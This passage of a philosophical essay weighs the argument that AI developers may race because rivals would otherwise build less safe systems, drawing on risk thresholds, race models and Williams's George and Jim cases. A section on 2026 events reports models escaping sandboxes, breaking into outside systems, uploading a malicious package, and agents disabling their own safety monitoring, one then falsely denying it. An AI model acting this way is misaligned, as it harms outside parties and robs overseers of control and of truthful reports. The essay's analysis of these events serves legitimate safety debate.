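If the careful developer races, it imposes 5 percentage points of risk and averts 8. In a population of eight billion, it imposes 400 million expected deaths and averts 640 million, a net gain of 240 million expected lives. This passes any ordinary fixed threshold, whether the required surplus is 99 lives or 100 million. But the averted risk is only 1.6 times the imposed risk, which fails a proportional threshold of 2 or 10.

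Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, used expected lives, a common measure in this debate, to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He wrote that if they could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The careful developer's net gain is thirty times as large, but the developer first has to add 400 million expected deaths, whereas the mathematicians wouldn't have to endanger anyone.

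Counting future generations widens the difference between the two thresholds. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. The net gain would then be 300 trillion expected lives, but the ratio would still be 1.6, because both numbers in it grow by the same factor. Under a fixed threshold, almost any improvement in humanity's chances would justify almost any imposed risk. A proportional threshold avoids this problem, though a multiple of 100 would still forbid imposing even a 1% chance of extinction, just as it forbade killing 80 million people.

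We can see what would improve the ratio by writing it out. Let *c* be the danger of the careful developer's system and *r* the danger of the rival's. Let *w* be the chance that the careful developer wins if it races, and *q* the chance that the rival succeeds if it doesn't. The imposed risk is *wc*. The averted risk is *qr* − (1 − *w*)*r*, the drop in the danger from the rival. Dividing the second by the first gives

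ratio = (*r* / *c*) × [1 − (1 − *q*) / *w*].

The part in square brackets can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than *r* / *c*. A developer that is twice as safe as its rival can therefore never avert more than twice the risk it imposes, however certain it is that the rival would go ahead. To pass a threshold of 10, it must be more than ten times as safe. That is impossible if its own danger is 10%, because the rival's system would need a more than 100% chance of killing everyone. If the careful developer cut its own danger to 1%, it would impose half a percentage point of risk and avert 8 points, a ratio of 16.

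The example also depends heavily on what the rival would do alone:

| Rival's chance of success if the careful developer abstains | Total risk if it abstains | Risk averted by racing | Ratio | Net effect of racing in expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 400 million saved |
| 90% | 18% | 8 points | 1.6 | 240 million saved |
| 75% | 15% | 5 points | 1.0 | None |
| 60% | 12% | 2 points | 0.4 | 240 million lost |

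If the rival's chance falls below 75%, racing raises the total risk, and even a utilitarian should tell the careful developer to stay out. Racing guarantees that somebody builds the system, whereas abstaining leaves some chance that nobody does. A developer that can't decide whether the rival's chance is 90% or 60%, and thinks the two equally likely, should treat it as 75% and expect to save nobody. (What the evidence suggests about real rivals is a separate question.)

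The imposed risk also changes as the race goes on. When the careful developer enters, it imposes 5 points, because it may well lose. If it wins, switching on its system imposes the full 10. An absolute ban on imposing more than 7% would therefore allow it to enter the race but not to switch on its system. Under a proportional threshold, it would have to recalculate the ratio before switching on. If holding back would still leave the rival with a 90% chance of success, switching on the system would impose 10 points and avert 18, a ratio of 1.8, which still fails a threshold of 2.

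A defender of racing might object that a proportional threshold is the wrong test for this case. It makes sense when one bystander dies for the benefit of strangers, but here each person's own chance of being killed falls from 18% to 15%. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest asking what each individual could object to, and in this case there might be nothing.

This is a good objection, and it makes a ratio of 10 look too demanding, but it doesn't show that any improvement is enough. Of the 15 points of risk each person faces, 5 come from something the careful developer chose to do to them.

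### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote the post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. Threshold deontologists would not let anyone impose that risk to satisfy curiosity, however profound the questions, because answering them would not prevent a catastrophe.

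A month later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson came closer to meeting that condition. He explained that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at far more than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He gave the race to build generative AI about a 2% chance of playing a central part in humanity's extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central part in saving it. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

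Häggström takes Aaronson's defence of the 2% figure to be this hope that AI will rescue us from other threats. The defence doesn't depend on a careless rival, so it could justify building AI even if only one company could do it. But weighing a 2% risk against a 2% chance of rescue gives a ratio of 1, which no threshold deontologist would accept. To pass a threshold of 2, AI would need more than a 4% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and to pass a threshold of 10, more than 20%. AI built more slowly might also deal with the other threats. The extra risk of building it quickly would then have to be weighed only against what people would suffer in the meantime.

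Aaronson has since become more worried. He read a draft of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He then wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he was still less confident of disaster than they were, but was convinced that governments need to be more cautious about AI and wished he had reached that position earlier.

Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the current danger, which he puts at more than 10%. He warns against applying 2% to each release separately because the risks compound. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below one half at the 35th. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases down to 2% would mean limiting the risk of each one to about one in 1,700.

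This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. Perhaps there is a 2% chance that all systems of a certain kind are deadly, and otherwise none of them is. Surviving the first release would then show that the rest were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But companies release increasingly capable systems, and the safety of a weaker system is limited evidence about a stronger one.

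A proportional threshold does not protect against this kind of accumulation. If the developer that reduced its own danger to 1% races, the total risk is 10.5%, against 18% if it abstains, and it averts 16 times as much risk as it imposes. If the same race took place for each of ten generations of AI, with independent risks each time, the developer would pass a threshold of 10 in every round. Humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving all ten, compared with a one-in-seven chance if the developer had always abstained.

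## Choosing the lesser evil: does racing reduce the danger, and is there another way?

A developer that imposes AI risk to avert a greater one is relying on what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. The harm prevented must be much greater than the harm caused, the act must be likely to prevent it, and there must be no less harmful way to do so. To justify building, a developer that averts sixteen times as much risk as it imposes must still show that it meets the last two conditions.

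A hiker who breaks the window of a locked cabin to escape a blizzard can defend doing so because the damage is trivial compared with her life, the cabin will keep her warm, and she has no other shelter. Her defence would fail if the blizzard were a light shower, if the cabin had no roof, or if the key were hanging by the door. In the race argument, premises 1 to 3 are supposed to show that racing would reduce the danger, as the cabin's roof does for the hiker, and the end of premise 4 is supposed to show that there is no other way, as when there is no key.

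### Whether racing could be a duty

If a developer does meet the conditions, perhaps it is required to build, not just permitted to. Philosophers usually discuss this question using the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many deontologists think she may divert it. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, suspect that most of them would deny that she has to. They call this a lesser-evil option, meaning that she may do the lesser evil but doesn't have to.

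Helen Frowe (2018) argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that the bystander must pull the lever, though her view leaves some other lesser evils optional. The argument for a duty is that we usually have to save lives when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. Only the one person's right not to be killed stood in the way of saving the five, and if that right is outweighed, the bystander has no excuse for letting them die. Those who think pulling the lever is optional can answer that the person on the side track still has a claim against the bystander, who may reasonably decline to be the one who acts against it.

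If the case for a duty to choose the lesser evil carries over to AI, a developer with a sound race argument has to race, and Jacob Coxon may have been wrong to resign. If choosing the lesser evil is only optional, he and Evan Hubinger may both have acted permissibly. But then a company can't say that its rivals left it no choice, and it owes the people it endangers a reason for choosing to endanger them.

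Uncertainty makes it harder to explain how choosing the lesser evil could be optional. The classical rule for choosing under risk is to weight each reason by its probability, as Huemer does, and choose the act with the highest total. If pulling the lever has the highest total, it is a duty under this rule. Deontologists have loosened the rule so that people may refuse acts that demand too great a sacrifice, but pulling a lever requires no sacrifice from the bystander. Lazar and Graham conclude that if lesser-evil options exist, which they tentatively believe, deontologists need a new test of what is permissible under risk.

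Suppose the bystander doesn't know whether anyone is on the side track. She must pull the lever if the track is certainly empty, but she is only permitted to if someone is certainly there. Somewhere in between, the duty becomes an option, and we can't find that point by giving each act a single score. The same problem arises with AI. If a developer were certain that its own system was safe and would forestall a deadly one, building it would look like a duty. If the system had a 10% chance of killing everyone, building it would look like an option at most.

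### An emergency of one's own making

Developers can't plead an emergency quite as innocently as the hiker, because they help to cause it. Amodei concedes that leading the field "also accelerates the field". When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

A person who causes an emergency doesn't always lose the lesser-evil defence. A camper who carelessly starts a forest fire may burn a farmer's field to keep the fire from reaching a town. If morality forbade this, the townspeople would die because of his carelessness. But he is still responsible for the fire, and arguably for burning the field too. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, takes a similar approach. A person who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency can't use the defence against a charge that requires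 only recklessness or negligence.

An AI developer's position is worse than the camper's in one respect, because the camper has stopped dropping matches while the developer is still adding to the danger. Each new model a leading company trains gives its rivals another reason to hurry, and the company then cites their hurry as its reason to train the next. At most, the defence covers what the company does to contain existing danger. That includes adding new danger only if doing so is the least harmful way to contain the rest.

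### What models of a race predict

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models of such races to work out what must be true for a careful entrant to make everyone safer. The models can't establish how dangerous AI is.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the only AI that matters in the model. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without one, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing.

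Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the trailing team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking gives the trailing team an expected score of about *s* − *d*, and accepting defeat gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking has the higher expected score whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* if it wants to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

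This partly supports premise 3, since a longer lead lets a careful leader be more careful. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft by Currie (2026), likewise finds that a team with a large enough lead may be able to choose the safety level that is best for society and still win. But lowering enmity works just as well as lengthening the lead, and executives raise enmity when they tell their staff and their government that a rival's victory would be intolerable.

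Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that when states race to adopt a dangerous military technology, public information about capabilities is, on balance, less risky than private information. In their model, states cut safety drastically when they discover that their capabilities are close, but compete less when they discover that they are far apart. It is therefore unclear from these models whether opening AI companies to outsiders would make a race less dangerous.

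In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, makes a different assumption about what causes the disaster. In the model, every player ends up with a working system, and the least restricted system sets the risk for everyone. Looser restrictions make a system stronger and so more likely to win. In a catastrophe, every player loses 1 unit. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize, which some players value more than others, and the losers get nothing.

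In any stable outcome of this model (with each player following a fixed plan), all players choose the same level of restriction. A player who is more cautious than the most reckless rival can loosen its restrictions a little and improve its chance of winning without adding danger, because the rival's system already sets the risk. It therefore loosens them until the two match. Only the player who values winning most determines how low the shared risk can stay, since that player has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further than the others.

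The model also depends on how decisive an advantage is, which Polborn represents by a number α. As an invented example, suppose that there are two players who both consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and that the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the strength of the strongest system.

| α | Chance that a system 10% stronger than its rival wins | Lowest risk of catastrophe the two players can sustain |
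|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 72% | 19% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

A developer with no rival would take no risk. Both players here fear catastrophe far more than they want to win, yet they run a 70% risk of catastrophe when a small advantage is decisive. Adding a third player lowers the 19% risk to about 18%, because loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors.

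If the real race resembles Polborn's model, premise 2 is false, because even a sincerely careful developer adopts the same restrictions as everyone else once it competes to win. Premise 2 fits better with Armstrong's model, in which only the winner's safety matters. Armstrong's model may be right for a superintelligence that decides everything at once. Polborn's seems closer to the dangers that have appeared so far, because agents from several companies have attacked outsiders, regardless of which company was ahead.

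Polborn has since written *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) with Wioletta Dziuda and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the new model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

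Here more competitors make the race more dangerous, because splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would lose on average if anyone achieved AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

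That explains rather well how executives can warn about extinction while investing billions in AI, but it doesn't justify racing as a lesser evil. The firm in the model joins because the prize is worth having and it will face the danger whether or not it joins. A lesser-evil justification requires that racing make the people in danger safer, and in this model a firm could rationally race while making everyone else's prospects worse.

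The researchers also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. That result is a problem for the race argument, which depends on a rival's speed being fixed.

### How far behind the rivals are

Premise 1 depends on how soon somebody else would build the same thing. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those figures are right, the withdrawal of one American company would delay the frontier by a few months at most. Amodei has an interest in describing the race as close, but nobody in the dispute seems to put the gap between American companies at several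 years.

If every American company stopped, the delay would probably be much longer than 6 to 12 months. That is how long Chinese developers take to reach a level someone else has already shown to be possible. After catching up, they would have to make new advances themselves, with fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

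Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, and better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Still, the evidence supports premise 1 much more strongly for a single company than for the United States as a whole. A company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would gain the world little time, but that argument doesn't apply to a government that could stop all its companies together.

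### Whether careful companies raise standards or speed others up

Amodei now explains that by a race to the top he means that a company should show that responsible practices are possible and let the market spread them, not that it should beat careless developers to powerful AI. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

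This claim comes from an interested party, though the mechanism is believable. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access and has since begun working with them. A White House accord on superintelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That order fits the mechanism, but it is hard to know whether Anthropic's commitment led to the recommendation.

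Nobody has a comparable measurement of how much Anthropic has sped others up. Amodei admits the tension but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, citing the revenue and the parts of its commercial lead that it gave up. Those sacrifices show that Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution, but not how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if Anthropic had not existed, and premise 3 depends on that.

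He also admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. This bears on whether racing is necessary, because if a company in third place can also publish its safety methods, attract conscientious staff and embarrass its rivals, it can raise standards without building the most dangerous systems in the world. A defender of racing has to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra danger, not just that good examples influence other companies.

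### How careful the careful companies are

Events in 2026 gave outsiders their best evidence yet on premise 2. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company tests models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

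Anthropic had similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

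OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

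The gap between nineteen and four is weaker evidence of a difference between the companies than the false denial, because companies decide what to publish and a company that looks harder finds more. Lying about disabled monitoring is also more worrying than recklessness in a botched test. Even so, nothing in these records suggests that Anthropic is more than ten times as safe as OpenAI, which a proportional threshold of 10 would require. Good values also don't prevent ordinary mistakes such as connecting a test environment wrongly.

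### A pause with a condition attached

Like the hiker who still has to look for the key, a developer has to look for another way, and one possibility is a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped capability research, halting its frontier training runs and possibly also smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition beforehand, and then work with other companies and countries to improve the definition. Researchers would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. Training would resume if the pause didn't lead others to pause.

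This avoids Scott Alexander's main complaint about people who demand that companies stop regardless of what their rivals do, which is that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Irving says Alexander admits, deep into his post, that he is arguing against a weak version of the idea. They also disagree about which pause is easier to get. Irving denies that a conditional pause must be easier to sell to companies than an unconditional one, because it commits them to acting on ambiguous evidence. If a rival stops its largest training runs but continues with smaller experiments, somebody has to decide whether that counts as joining the pause. Companies don't often act on such ambiguous evidence.

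Pausing first can lower the overall danger even when the rival is unlikely to join. In the invented race from the previous section, the danger is 10% if the careful developer wins and 20% if the rival does, so an even contest gives a total of 15%. Suppose that the total falls to 5% if both pause. Suppose also that if the careful developer pauses alone and later resumes, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 45%, which raises the total to 15.5%. Pausing first then lowers the overall danger as long as the rival has at least a 5% chance of joining. If a failed pause instead cuts the careful developer's chance of winning to 30%, the rival needs about a one-in-six chance of joining.

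So the case for trying doesn't require much optimism, provided the pause is short compared with the lead. A company whose lead is less than a month, as one critic expects Anthropic's to be, could lose all of it during a six-week pause.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether rivals respond to a pause. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic halted some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic was responding to its own agents' unauthorised actions, so OpenAI's pause may not have caused Anthropic's. But OpenAI's pause did not lead Anthropic to speed up to take advantage. By 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in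 *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. When Amodei called for a slowdown soon afterwards, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a useful test of how much delay a company can withstand. Amodei says Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, though press reports focused on the release of new models. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price proves little, but it gives no reason to think a six-week delay is too much for a leading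 company.

The delay differs from Irving's pause because Anthropic made rivals no offer with it. Amodei explained it as a way to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had already decided to give up much of what a conditional pause would require, and could have asked for something in return.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants governments to try a similar approach. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if that fails and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many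 years, far more than any American lead could provide.

According to a critic's summary in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks any pause that politicians enact would be worse than none. He expects it to be unilateral, to ignore the danger of extinction, and therefore to lack important parts, such as export controls. This objection is plausible for legislation written by a coalition with mixed motives, but weaker against a pause that one company designs for itself and can end when it likes.

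### What developers proposed in 2026

Other proposals rely on coordination among companies and countries. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

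The letter calls for the ability to slow down but not for an actual slowdown, so a company could agree with all of it and keep racing. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, and each of their companies gives the others a reason to race. A developer that believes its rivals are indifferent to the danger has to explain why their most senior scientists signed the same letter.

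Amodei's November plan goes further, suggesting five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

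Critics doubt that this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Lifland reads the plan as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Two weeks is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would greatly reduce the danger.

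On the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the limits would move over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

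Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. It is encouraging that two fierce competitors were arguing about how to measure a limit instead of whether to have one, but the exchange also shows that they were far from an enforceable agreement.

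### Whether an agreement would defeat the defence

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, disputes that description. There is a good reason to doubt it if developers want what the race argument assumes they want. If a company that races alone is sure to succeed, the invented figures for the careful developer and its rival give the following chances that everyone dies:

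| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer races | 15% | 10% |
| Careful developer stops | 20% | 5% |

A careful developer that cares only about survival should race if its rival races, since a 15% risk is better than a 20% risk, but stop if its rival stops. It has no reason to cheat on an agreement it trusts its rival to keep, so it needs assurance that the rival will comply more than it needs the threat of punishment. Racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if the developer also wants something besides survival, such as the profits or power that come with winning.

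If the rival accepted these figures and cared only about survival, it would stop no matter what the careful developer did, because its own system is the more dangerous one. But the rival probably believes that it is the careful developer. Two companies could each read this table with that belief and decide to race in order to protect humanity.

An available agreement therefore defeats the lesser-evil defence, just as a hiker may not smash a window while the owner is holding out the key. One company can't make an agreement alone, however, and hoping that its rival will sign doesn't protect anyone in the meantime. But each company can offer to stop if the other does, on terms that outsiders can check. If neither makes such an offer, neither can say that it had no less harmful option.

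Developers usually say that they are racing while also asking for coordination. That can be enough if waiting for an answer would be disastrous, just as the hiker may break in if she would freeze before the owner replied. If there is time to wait, asking doesn't justify racing, just as calling the owner wouldn't justify breaking in before getting an answer. Racing can also make an agreement harder to reach, because it convinces rivals that the offer is a trick to slow them down. Vitalik Buterin thinks that Alexander's fallback plan has this problem. He argues that, despite its thoughtful tone, the plan is nearly the same as an open bid for dominance, since in both the self-described good side accelerates to stay ahead of the bad one.

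Opponents of a pause sometimes argue against a different proposal, which makes an agreement look less available than it is. In Alexander's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter adds that a pause on training new systems would let people in both countries keep using existing ones. Doubts about whether China would agree, or would cheat, are serious, but they don't show that an offer would fail. They are reasons to test an offer and to work on verification.

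Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first reason would lose most of its force if those states joined a pause that others could verify. The other two would still apply, but neither describes a greater evil that racing prevents. A developer that would reject a mutual pause for the sake of AI's benefits can't also claim that it is forced to race only because its rivals won't pause.

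## "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Suppose a careful developer has offered to stop, no rival has accepted, and one rival really would build the same system with fewer precautions. The developer can then truthfully make the substitution claim that if it refrained, another developer would do the same or worse. We don't usually treat this as much of an excuse. Proving that another gang had planned to rob the same house that night doesn't help a burglar in court. But when everyone's life may depend on the result, it would be strange to require a developer to ignore what its rival is about to do.

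### George and Jim

Bernard Williams invented the two most famous cases of this kind for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a contemporary of his who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

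Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, picked at random as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of the captives. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

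Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. He expected many people to doubt that the answer about George could be right. He thought Jim probably should shoot, but he did not think this was obvious. In his view, utilitarians leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". They believe in what he called negative responsibility, which makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, if Jim refuses, he is as responsible for the twenty deaths as if he had fired the shots.

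Williams objected that this ignores Pedro's own choice. Jim's refusal gives Pedro an opportunity to shoot but doesn't make him do it. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, a developer that stays out of the race does not make its rival build anything, and a rival that skips its safety tests can't blame the developer for leaving it no choice. But Williams also thought Jim could hardly say that the captives were none of his business. A developer that expects its rival to kill people has to take that into account, even though the rival would do the killing.

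Defenders of racing would probably prefer to compare developers to Jim, because his case for taking part is strong. The captive he shoots would have died anyway, and he prevents twenty killings by committing one. Racing is rarely so easy to justify. In the invented race described earlier, everyone's risk of death is 18% if the careful developer abstains and 15% if it races. A version of Jim's case with those figures would have a hundred captives. If Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot 18 of them, picked at random. If Jim joins in, he will shoot 5 and Pedro will shoot 10. Joining in saves three lives and improves every captive's chances, but many people who would tell Jim to shoot one of the original twenty would hesitate to tell him to shoot five of these.

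Williams admitted that examples like his leave things out. George's story arbitrarily limits his options, and Jim's leaves aside the question of how he came to be in the square. Both omissions matter for AI because a company may have other ways to reduce the danger and because, unlike Jim, who was there by accident, it chose to compete.

### No difference and a small difference

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist in George's position and pointed out that the excuse "someone else would have done it" would also cover a hired killer or a person running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody will always be willing to take those jobs. Few of us would accept the excuse from either of them. Yet Glover thought that people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences would find it very hard to answer. He began by separating the claim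 that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none, which people often confuse.

A small difference can still matter. Glover gives the example of a household that leaves a heater on during an electricity shortage, which might prolong the community's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody could notice that, but if enough households do the same, everybody sits in the dark.

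To show that such tiny harms count, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts about doing it again. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm they do together, a rule he called the principle of divisibility.

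The same principle applies to AI companies that speed one another up. Suppose twelve competing companies each bring dangerous AI forward by a month. Each can truthfully say that a month is very little compared with the size of the problem. But together they bring it forward by a year, and Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The weapons scientist claims instead that if an equally good chemist would take the job, the same weapons will exist either way, so there is no added harm to divide up. Glover answered by looking at the side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research, while his replacement might not have chosen other work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and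 secretly works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

These are good reasons, but Glover admitted that they aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing. The same is true of employees at an AI company. Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted a lot of attention, but the fiftieth researcher to resign is unlikely to attract as much.

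A company is harder to replace than George because his laboratory has one vacancy, which one chemist will fill, whereas the AI race has no fixed number of places. When a new company enters, the others don't drop out. They may well speed up, in which case the newcomer has added to the danger. The argument that taking part makes no difference is therefore usually weaker for a company than for an employee.

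The developer in the race argument also claims more than Glover's scientist did. It says that it will make things better, because whoever replaced it would be less careful. If that is true, it is a much better reason than "it makes no difference", but it needs more evidence. Like the scientist, the developer has to show that somebody else would do the work, but it also has to show that the replacement would be less careful.

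### One infringement to prevent five

A deontologist can accept all of this and still say the developer should refuse, because a constraint governs each person's own actions. The rule against killing still applies to a surgeon when five other surgeons are about to break it.

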